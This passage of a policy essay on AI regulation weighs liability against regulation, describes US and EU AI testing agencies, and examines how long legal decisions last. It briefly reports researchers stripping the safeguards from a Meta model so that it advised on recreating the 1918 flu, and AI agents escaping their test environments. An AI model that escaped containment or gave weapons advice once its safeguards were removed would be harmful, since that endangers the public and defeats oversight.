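The precaution is worth its $30 million cost only if the harm is more than $6 billion, because 0.5 percent of $6 billion is $30 million. The company decides wrongly because it counts only the $2 billion it could lose, and the regulator decides wrongly because it underestimates the harm. A richer company that could pay the full $10 billion but had only a 50 percent chance of being sued would also skip the precaution, because it would expect to save only $25 million by taking it.

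Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The combination also fails in this example, since neither the law nor the fear of a lawsuit makes the company act. Its benefit appears across many companies and precautions, where the regulator sets a minimum and liability pushes companies that can pay to go further. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $5 million and cuts the chance of the same harm by 0.2 percentage points. The company with $2 billion would save only $4 million by taking it, but the regulator sees a gain of $8 million and requires it. A company with $8 billion in assets would save $40 million by taking the $30 million precaution, so it would do so without an order.

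When people can sue companies, a regulator can usually set a lower standard than it would otherwise need, because liability makes up part of the difference. But if companies have very few assets or seldom face lawsuits, liability adds nothing, and the standard should be as high as it would be if nobody could sue.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their AI models than officials do, which favors liability. But rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them, so few would sue, which favors regulation.

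AI companies vary widely in their ability to pay for harm. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so it could probably cover a $10 billion harm, but most startups could not. No company could pay for a pandemic that began with a chatbot's instructions, even if investigators managed to trace it back to the chatbot.

Shavell also considered the case in which the regulator knows something that companies do not. If companies underestimate a danger, liability leads them to take even less care, and regulation can correct the mistake. A government that tested many developers' models, or had intelligence about how criminals used them, might have such knowledge. But he assumes that courts measure harm correctly and that regulators want only to minimize total costs, and neither assumption can be relied on for a new technology that politicians are fighting over.

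### Certification by an agency, blame by a court

Scherer's proposal combines the two methods. Congress would pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act stating its aims, which would include making AI safe, subject to human control and aligned with human interests. The Act would create an agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Experts with AI experience would staff the agency, and its board would define AI, subject to Congress's approval.

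A company seeking certification would have to give the agency the system's complete source code, a description of where it had tested the system, and the results. The agency would then run its own tests. It could certify a system for some uses only and approve new versions by a faster route modeled on the one for generic drugs.

Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company had taken too little care. Companies behind an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for the harm however careful they had been. Liability would also be joint, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any company in the chain of development and sale. If the companies behind a certified system could not pay, victims could claim from a fund the agency ran. Courts would decide whether the system that caused the harm was still the certified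 version and, if not, who had changed it.

The plan would give courts easier work where no agency had examined the system. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes that a court applying strict liability needs to measure only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also decide how much care was appropriate. For certified systems, judges would have the agency's file to help them decide that.

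Two drawbacks follow from Shavell's work. Under negligence, a company that has taken proper care does not pay for the remaining accidents, so it has a reason to sell its system more widely than is good for society. Strict liability does little to deter startups that could not pay a large judgment, so they would have the least reason to seek certification.

Other changes since 2016 make the plan harder to carry out. Source code now reveals little about a leading AI model, because its behavior comes mostly from numbers that it learned in training. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin call these numbers "vast, inscrutable matrices" and note that models acquire abilities that surprise their developers. Testers would therefore have to look for abilities that nobody had planned.

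Someone can also alter a model after it passes review. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Courts could still hold whoever made such a change responsible, as Scherer proposed, but that person would probably have no money to pay damages.

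Scherer wanted to exempt early testing from strict liability if it took place in a closed environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, pointed to cases in summer 2026 of AI agents escaping their environment. A developer could no longer assume that a test was harmless because its environment was closed.

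The agency would also be less independent than Scherer wanted. His plan relied on limits to the president's power to fire its leaders, but Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Congress has not created the agency, though a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs includes a similar idea, under which testers assigned by the government would check the largest developers' models before release.

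### The American testing center

The federal government's main office for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently to use the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping write voluntary standards and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

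Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their models before public release. But no company has to sign an agreement, and nobody has to act on the test results.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and the British institute's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Kornbluh compares the center's budget with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs, but the British comparison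 is fairer because the FDA has far more products to check.

The center's staff are better than its budget suggests. Transformer reports that they are widely regarded as some of the best technical talent in Washington. It identified Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the center's head of AI safety, but by the end of November Kornbluh was describing him as an OpenAI board member. His move is the kind of loss Scherer predicted, since private companies want to hire the same few people.

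The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute now runs the center as acting director.

Skilled staff had little effect on the government's biggest decision about AI in 2026. The center appears to have tested the technology only days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended mostly on a struggle among people close to the president. The article also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their new models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The difference may reflect what each office agreed to publish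 as well as what it found.

In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd raised the reports with two White House officials that month in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). Publishing safety information is one of the few things an agency can do quickly about a new technology, so the halt removed one of the center's main uses. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three of the center's senior staff would move to the White House and report to the same two officials. By November, according to ABC News, the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

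Bills in Congress would give the center more money and a basis in law. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million, and the narrower AI Security and Innovation Act would raise funding to $20 million and write the center's duties into law. More money would let the center test more models, but it would not require developers to fix the problems testers found.

### The EU AI Office

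The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 to oversee the AI Act, and the office has legal powers that CAISSI lacks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and require corrections (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

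The EU AI Office is larger than CAISSI but still small for its job. Before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Either figure is about a quarter of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

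The office has struggled to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, which then had about 125 staff, still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed. However, it has hired researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. It also has the power to ask developers for facts that it lacks the staff to discover, but it needs enough experts to notice a misleading answer.

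### Competence and perceived legitimacy

The features that make an agency competent can make it look undemocratic. Congress can protect an agency's specialists from political pressure, but this also distances them from voters. In 1937, a presidential committee called the independent agencies a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government".

Some questions about AI remain policy questions even when experts are asked to settle them. Testers can measure how often scoring software rejects good applicants, but not how many wrong rejections are acceptable in return for faster hiring. Kaminski warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation "can cloak what are really policy decisions as technical decisions". She adds that it handles hard-to-count harms badly, and that it usually assumes people will use the technology and tries to make that use safer. Someone who thinks software should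 never judge job applicants could read an agency's excellent study of error rates and feel that nobody had considered their objection. Congress has the best democratic claim to decide such questions, though it has the least technical knowledge.

In Feinstein's experiment, expertise increased perceived legitimacy when the experts were insulated from politics. If that result applies to AI testing, CAISSI's closeness to the White House may reduce public trust in its findings even if its tests are just as good, though some people expect that closeness to bring it more prominence and money. Keeping the findings secret reduces trust further, because outside experts cannot check them.

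People may credit a court ruling with more knowledge than the judge had. Someone who knew only that Meta had won *Kadrey v. Meta* might conclude that the court had examined AI training and found it harmless to authors. The judge found only that these thirteen authors hadn't proved that it harmed them.

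## How long decisions last

Suppose a federal rule requiring employers to tell job applicants when software scores them has been on the books for ten years. If the agency stopped checking on employers in the third year, many of them probably ignore the rule. And if employers have since moved from scores to interviews by an AI agent, even strict enforcement may do nothing for a rejected applicant.

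A decision can remain formally in effect for decades after officials stop enforcing it or the technology changes. Because AI changes so fast, the durability of a decision about it also depends on how long the decision still fits the technology.

The printed law doesn't reliably show which rules are in force. According to *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2025), a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, one set of FCC rules was printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules, for about a year without ever taking effect. The same notice deleted rules on competition between local telephone companies that a federal appeals court had struck down roughly 25 years earlier. A law can also be valid but have no effect, like the law that established the Office of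 Technology Assessment, which has no funding.

Federal email privacy law, for example, has outlasted the assumptions behind it. A 1986 statute allowed investigators to get emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive at the time, and Congress assumed that people who left a message on a server for six months had abandoned it. The provision has not been repealed, although a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, and the Justice Department now normally gets one.

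### How decisions end

The losing side in a federal civil case usually has 30 days to appeal. Once no appeal is left, the judgment binds the parties more or less permanently, but the precedent it sets is less secure. A higher court can reject it in a later case, and the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. Judges can also narrow a precedent by holding that it does not apply to new facts.

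Congress can override a precedent that interprets a statute. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a worker who was paid less because of her sex had to complain within 180 days of the employer's original pay decision, even if she learned of it years later. Congress changed the law 20 months later. Congress cannot override a precedent that interprets the Constitution, so the justices feel freer to correct those rulings themselves. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that respect for precedent is "at its weakest in constitutional cases". The rulings on AI training and copyright interpret a statute, so Congress could override any of them, including a future one from the Supreme Court.

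Repealing a rule normally takes the same procedure as issuing one, but uncontested repeals are faster. The FCC has been using direct final rules, which take effect unless someone objects. In March 2026, Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency had cut roughly 1,274 rule provisions in a year (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). He called them "deadwood", so the figure is a poor guide to how fast the agency could repeal a contested rule.

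Courts can set a rule aside or block it before it takes effect. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, which requires no notice, comments or reasons. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to act against someone.

Congress can repeal or amend a federal statute only by passing another one. It can also postpone the date a statute takes effect, and courts can strike a statute down if it violates the Constitution. The executive branch can also decline to enforce it. The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but a court can enforce this duty only if somebody has standing to sue. A statute that lets private people sue companies directly is harder for the executive branch to nullify, because they can bring cases even if the government does not.

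### Net neutrality from 2015 to 2025

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or slow down lawful websites, or favor some over others. The legal dispute is over which of two categories in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 applies to broadband, because Congress did not say. A telecommunications service carries information without changing it, as a telephone line does, and the FCC can regulate its provider strictly. An information service offers the capability to acquire, store or process information, and the FCC has little power over it. After a federal appeals court threw out most of an earlier set of rules in 2014, the FCC could require net neutrality only by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service.

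In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC moved internet service into a more heavily regulated category and adopted open internet rules. Internet providers asked the D.C. Circuit appeals court to block the rules while it considered their lawsuit. The court refused on June 11, and the rules took effect the next day, according to Kelley Drye's *Open Internet Rules Become Effective Today, June 12* (2015). Under President Trump, the FCC voted in December 2017 to return internet service to the lighter category. The repeal took effect on June 11, 2018, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date of Restoring Internet Freedom Order* (2018). Under President Biden, the FCC voted in April 2024 to reinstate the rules, starting on July 22.

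This time the providers filed challenges in eight federal appeals courts, and a lottery sent the case to the Sixth Circuit. The court postponed the rules' start by two weeks, then on August 1, 2024, blocked them until the end of the case (*In re MCP No. 185*, 2024). It set them aside on January 2, 2025.

| FCC decision | Took effect | Ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 rules | June 12, 2015 | June 11, 2018 | One day short of three years |
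| 2017 repeal | June 11, 2018 | Still in force | Almost eight and a half years by December 2026 |
| 2024 rules | Never | January 2, 2025 | None |

The net neutrality rules that providers had to follow changed only twice in this period, despite the policy's reputation for constant reversal. Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, pointed out in 2024 that the lighter classification had applied for all but three of the previous 28 years. The repeal has lasted nearly three times as long as the rules it ended. One reason is that the Senate did not give Biden's FCC a Democratic majority until September 2023, more than halfway through his term. A decision not to regulate continues without any effort from its supporters, while those who want a new rule must assemble a majority, finish the rulemaking process and win in court.

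The requirement that internet providers tell the public how they manage their networks, how well their service performs and on what terms they sell it survived every reversal. The court that threw out most of the earlier rules in 2014 left it in place, and the FCC kept a version of it in 2017 and restored that version to the code in 2025. This single case suggests that a duty to disclose may last longer than a ban, perhaps because companies have less reason to fight it. If so, a rule that employers must tell applicants about hiring software would have better prospects than a rule against using it.

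State laws also softened the effect of the reversals. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) notes that California, Washington and New York, among other states, adopted net neutrality policies. Federal appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state rules in an area it has no power to regulate, so when the FCC repealed its own rules on the ground that it lacked this power, it also lost the means to stop the states. California has enforced its law since 2021. According to Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025), the state laws influence what providers do across the country, so providers' practices have probably changed less than federal law has.

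### How *Loper Bright* ended the reversals

The FCC could change its reading of the same words because of *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling. Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. In *Brand X* (2005), the Court applied *Chevron* to uphold the FCC's view that cable internet was an information service, and added that the FCC could change its view later if it gave good reasons.

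The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 net neutrality rules and later upheld their repeal, because it only had to decide whether each reading of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 was permissible, not which was correct. Every new administration could therefore reclassify broadband as long as it explained why.

The Supreme Court ended this on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, two months after the FCC had reinstated its rules. The case was about whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the justices found *Chevron* incompatible with the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies work and how courts review them. Judges must now use their own judgment to find a statute's best reading, which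 does not change with a new President.

The Sixth Circuit applied *Loper Bright* to broadband in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), writing that doing so "means we can end the FCC's vacillations." The court reasoned that internet providers offer customers the capability to retrieve and use information from websites, which is how the 1996 Act defines an information service. The FCC therefore had no power to impose its net neutrality rules.

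The ruling stops the FCC from reversing itself on this question, but the answer could still change. Four groups that had defended the rules in court said in August 2025 that they would not appeal, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). One of their lawyers, Andrew Jay Schwartzman, argued that the Sixth Circuit had contradicted two other appeals courts, and he expected the issue to reach the Supreme Court in a later case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025). No other appeals court has to follow the Sixth Circuit. A future FCC could issue the rules again, and the lottery could send the challenge to judges who read the 1996 Act differently. If the Supreme Court then decided what the Act means, its ruling would bind commissions of either party until Congress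 changed the wording.

*Loper Bright* also doesn't affect choices that Congress has clearly left to an agency. If a statute told a labor agency to define "AI score" and update the definition as it saw fit, one administration could widen the definition and the next could narrow it, as long as each followed the procedure and gave reasons.

The decision left in place earlier rulings that upheld specific agency actions under *Chevron*. The Sixth Circuit took "specific" literally and held that *Brand X* protected only the FCC's 2002 order and did not control its review of the FCC's 2024 order. The Congressional Research Service concludes that old orders may be safe while new ones are open to challenge, even if both rest on the same legal theory. An agency that amends an old rule to cover new technology may therefore lose protection that it would have kept by leaving the rule alone. This makes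 rules last longer but probably makes them fit new technology less well.

An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI also risks losing in court under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. The Sixth Circuit relied on the doctrine when it blocked the FCC's net neutrality rules in 2024. It considered net neutrality a major question partly because Congress and the states had debated it for decades. In 2025 a different panel of the court struck down the rules without needing the doctrine. A broad AI rule based on a statute from the 1970s would almost certainly face a major questions challenge.

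### The president's power to fire agency heads

Congress has often tried to make agencies' policies more stable by limiting when a president can fire their leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and under its statute a president could fire one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these faults, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

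The Supreme Court ruled for the President on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, and that officials who use it on his behalf must answer to him, so he must be able to fire them. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had called the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts held that writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court are all uses of executive power. The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

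The 1935 decision had lasted 91 years, but its practical force had faded long before then. The Supreme Court applied it to another agency's members only once, in 1958. The Court refused to extend it in 2010 and 2020, and by 2025 lower-court judges disagreed about which agencies it still covered. Roberts described this history as a long retreat from the decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that few cases arose because the rule was clear, and that Congress had relied on it to build dozens of agencies. She also thought that the Constitution values stable government as well as accountability to the President, and that companies and citizens had made plans assuming that some decisions would not depend on political favor.

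The justices did not decide whether the same rule applies to specialized courts such as the Tax Court. They treated the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, separately, and on the same day ruled against the President's attempt to fire one of its governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls this a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes it more broadly, as upholding the governors' removal protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

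An AI regulator would have no such history. Mukunda (2026) argues in *AI has no future without credible regulation* that the decision makes it "functionally impossible" to build a nonpartisan expert agency for AI. Congress could still require members from both parties and give them long terms, but a new president could fire the other party's members on the first day. Mukunda also worries about the agency's staff, because the administration can now strip up to 50,000 career officials of their protection from firing by reclassifying them. A tester who found a favored company's model unsafe could lose her job for reporting it.

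His conclusion is too strong, because the old protection never produced the agency he describes. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, notes that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise. Sotomayor accepts that the FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. The FCC, also a bipartisan commission, reversed itself in 2015, 2017 and 2024, all before the ruling. Losing the protection probably makes such reversals quicker and more complete, but they were already common.

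Firing an AI regulator's leaders would affect enforcement first, because their successors could drop every investigation in their first week. The agency's rules would stay in force until repealed, and the successors would still have to take public comments and justify any repeal in court.

Congress has other ways to slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. On a commission with three members from the President's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would stop either party from repealing a rule alone, but also from updating it, or enforcing it if enforcement needed a vote. A president who preferred no regulation could leave the commission with too few members to act. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board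 lacked the members it needed to decide cases for most of the year.

Roberts distinguished agencies that exercise executive power from bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature", which can assist Congress. The opinion may therefore let Congress create a body to test AI models and publish the results, and protect its leaders from removal by the President, as long as the body could not order anyone to do anything. A separate agency under the President's control would decide whether to act, so the findings would be more independent of the President than the rules. The justices did not rule on such a body, so this design carries some legal risk.

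Gorsuch also asks whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress can't easily take that power back, because a president can veto the bill. Anyone drafting a law to create an AI agency now has to assume that the agency's powers will outlast the people Congress intended to hold them, and that a president the drafters distrust will eventually use those powers.

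### Statutes that started late or went unenforced

Statutes have the best reputation for durability. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call proposals for AI legislation "more durable" than the executive branch's improvised measures. For example, the government lifted its export-control order against Anthropic within weeks, after informal negotiations. But three recent technology statutes have not been very durable either.

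In April 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American operations of its video app TikTok by January 19, 2025. Members feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app or face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, rejecting the argument that it violated freedom of speech.

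Few statutes have had stronger support when they took effect than the TikTok law, but TikTok went offline for less than a day. On January 20, just after taking office, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump did not certify this, but renewed his order several times. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so rival apps and parents could not sue under it.

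In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture and kept a stake of just under 20 percent. By then the law had been in force for a year without being enforced, but it still had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks after the deadline, until the Justice Department assured them that they would not be liable. The threat of penalties from a later administration may also have pushed ByteDance toward a sale. Critics doubt that the deal meets the law's terms, because the new company licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. Only the government can challenge the deal under the law.

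The European Union postponed parts of its AI Act before they began to apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with different duties beginning on different dates. Rules for high-risk uses, which include software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Employers would then have had to tell applicants they were using such software. Similar rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due a year later. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for uses such as hiring to December 2, 2027, and the rules for products to August 2, 2028.

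The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for hiring software by 16 months and its rules for products by 12. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Industry had also complained about the cost. Firms that had already prepared for the original date gained nothing from doing so, and rejected job applicants will wait until the end of 2027 for a right that legislators agreed on in 2023. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, in August 2025, and the Commission has started to use its powers over their developers.

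In 2024, Colorado's legislature became the first in an American state to pass a broad law on AI in decisions about people. The Colorado AI Act would have required companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take care to avoid discrimination and to tell the people affected. Governor Jared Polis signed it but urged legislators to change it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. They could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed the start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, before the Act had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027.

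### Whether statutes last longest

Statutes tend to stay in force longest. The obstacles that make a statute hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. The definitions that the Sixth Circuit interpreted in its 2025 net neutrality decision had not changed since 1996, though the FCC had read them in opposite ways at different times. Lawmakers introduced bills to settle the issue in several Congresses, but none became law.

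Court precedents can also last for decades. *Humphrey's Executor* lasted 91 years. *Chevron* lasted 40, and according to the Cato Institute, more than 18,000 federal opinions had cited it by the time it was overruled. These are famous cases, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary ruling lasts, but they show that a court decision can outlast most political coalitions. When a decision interprets the Constitution, Congress cannot overturn it by statute.

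Statutes do not have a clear lead in enforcement. The three laws above are not a fair sample, because they became well known through their troubles, while officials enforce thousands of other statutes without attracting attention. They do show that a new technology law is weakest between its passage and its starting date, a gap of nine months for TikTok, two years for the EU's hiring rules and about 20 months for Colorado. During the gap, opponents could lobby for changes, and nobody had yet come to depend on the law. Companies that have paid to comply may even want a law to continue, so that their competitors have to pay too.

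Whether a law keeps its effect depends heavily on who can enforce it. One official could suspend the TikTok law, but nobody in the government can suspend the Copyright Act in the same way, because copyright owners bring their own lawsuits. The publishers' case is continuing even though the Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on training. Precedents are similarly hard to suspend, because any litigant can cite them and lower courts must follow them.

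A statute that let rejected applicants sue would probably last through a change of president better than one that relied on an agency or the attorney general for enforcement. But it would also have the weaknesses of courts, including conflicting rulings, long delays and victims who never learn they could sue.

### When the technology changes

Durability is a disadvantage when a decision no longer fits the technology it governs. In 2025 a federal court decided how the government may regulate broadband by applying categories that Congress adopted in 1996, based on a distinction the FCC drew in 1980 between basic and enhanced telephone services. The AI Act nearly had the same problem. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. If they had finished a year earlier, the Act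 might have contained very little about the most widely used AI systems.

Ramzanali and Lenhart compare the use of old laws on new technology to "technical debt", the shortcuts in software that make every later change harder. They want Congress to pass suitable laws and create a new expert agency instead. Mukunda puts more weight on stability. He writes that "even a bad regime is better than an unstable one" for an industry that invests years ahead, because companies can plan around a rule they dislike but not around rules that change every four years. This is a reasonable view of what investors need, but it is less convincing for job applicants, because a stable rule can stop protecting them once employers change their software.

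Legislators can keep a law's main duty fixed and make the details easy to change. One way is to set a date when the law expires unless the legislature renews it. Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Expiry dates can also end a law that its supporters still want. Congress banned some semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004, when its supporters no longer had the votes to renew it.

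A legislature can also let an agency update the rules. American copyright law has done this with digital locks since 1998. Breaking the lock on a film or a program is generally illegal, but every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides which exceptions to allow. People have won exceptions for repairing tractors and for unlocking phones to use on another network. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew the exception for newly bought phones. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the decision, and Congress restored the exception in 2014. In 2024 researchers who wanted to test AI models for bias asked for an exception and did not get one, because the Copyright Office thought the locks were not their main obstacle.

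The AI Act requires regular reviews and lets the Commission update parts of the law. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and it can add or remove uses unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It can also change the threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Few models exceeded that threshold when legislators agreed on it in 2023, but many do now. These powers last five years and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council refuses.

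Letting an agency update a rule helps keep it suited to the technology but makes it less stable. Whoever can update a rule can also weaken it, and in the United States the President can now usually fire that person at will. Legislators can limit the damage by keeping the duty in the statute and delegating only the list of tools or the numerical thresholds.

A legislature that sets a review date also has to decide what happens if nobody acts by then. Exemptions from the US ban on bypassing digital locks lapse unless the Librarian of Congress renews them, while the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses stays in force until someone changes it. If a law requires employers to disclose certain uses of AI in hiring, the list of those uses should probably stay in force too, because an outdated list would lead to a few unnecessary notices, while a lapsed one would leave applicants without notice.

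## Backlash against decisions

Backlash is a negative reaction that a decision causes, beyond the opposition that existed before it. Suppose a court orders employers to tell job applicants when software scores them, and a poll a year later finds that 55 percent of people oppose the order. The poll is not evidence of backlash, because 55 percent may have opposed the idea before the order.

People use "backlash" for four different reactions to a decision. Suppose a court rules that employers must tell job applicants when they use AI to screen them. Public opinion can turn against the policy, so that fewer people support it than before the ruling. Organized opponents can mobilize, for example when an employers' association hires lobbyists and pays for a candidate's campaign. Employers can refuse to send the notices. And another branch of government can reverse the decision, for example if Congress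 passes a statute canceling the requirement.

Any of these can happen without the others. A few large employers could persuade Congress to cancel a duty that most voters like. Loss of support for the institution itself, which the Supreme Court suffered after *Dobbs*, is also separate, because a person can think less of the Court without changing her mind about abortion.

### Comparing before and after

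To show any of these reactions, a researcher has to compare the situation before the decision with what followed. An association that spent $5 million a year on lobbying both before and after the ruling has not mobilized in response to it. A legislature that had already drafted its bill before the ruling may not have been reacting to the court.

Compliance is harder to judge, because it can't be measured before there is an order to comply with. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, most Southern school districts resisted by continuing to segregate, so their behavior didn't change. Prince Edward County, Virginia, did something new and worse when it closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964 rather than integrate them.

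Even a careful before-and-after comparison can mislead if opinion was already moving. Suppose support for telling applicants had been rising by three points a year and rose by only one point in the year after the ruling. Polls would show a gain, though the ruling may have left support two points lower than it would otherwise have been. Good studies therefore add a comparison group, such as states the decision didn't affect or people who by chance didn't hear about it.

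### The argument that court victories backfire

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg and the legal historian Michael Klarman are the best-known defenders of the view that winning in court can hurt a cause. *Courting Disaster* (Rosenberg 2005) points out that in the 1963–64 school year, almost a decade after *Brown*, only 1.2 percent of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy attended a non-segregated school. The schools changed after Congress offered them money to integrate and threatened to cut off funds if they stayed segregated. In the meantime, Rosenberg argues, the ruling energized the opponents of civil rights and diverted scarce money from organizing to lawsuits.

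He gives a similar account of *Roe v. Wade*. By 1972, eighteen states had loosened their abortion laws and doctors were performing nearly 600,000 legal abortions a year. After the ruling in 1973, the anti-abortion movement grew enormously, while the movement that had been changing state laws collapsed. Most hospitals never performed an abortion, so access depended on whether a clinic opened nearby.

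Klarman's version of the argument puts more weight on politics. He claimed that rulings ahead of public opinion "retard the cause they purport to advance" (quoted in Keck 2009, *Beyond Backlash*). Klarman and Rosenberg both applied the argument to same-sex marriage. In 1993, Hawaii's Supreme Court cast doubt on the state's refusal to marry same-sex couples. Congress responded in 1996 with the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied such marriages federal recognition, and more than 30 states had passed their own bans by the end of 1999. Massachusetts' highest court legalized same-sex marriage in 2003, and 23 states added bans to their constitutions by 2006. Rosenberg thought the campaign would have done better if its lawyers had never sued, or had lost.

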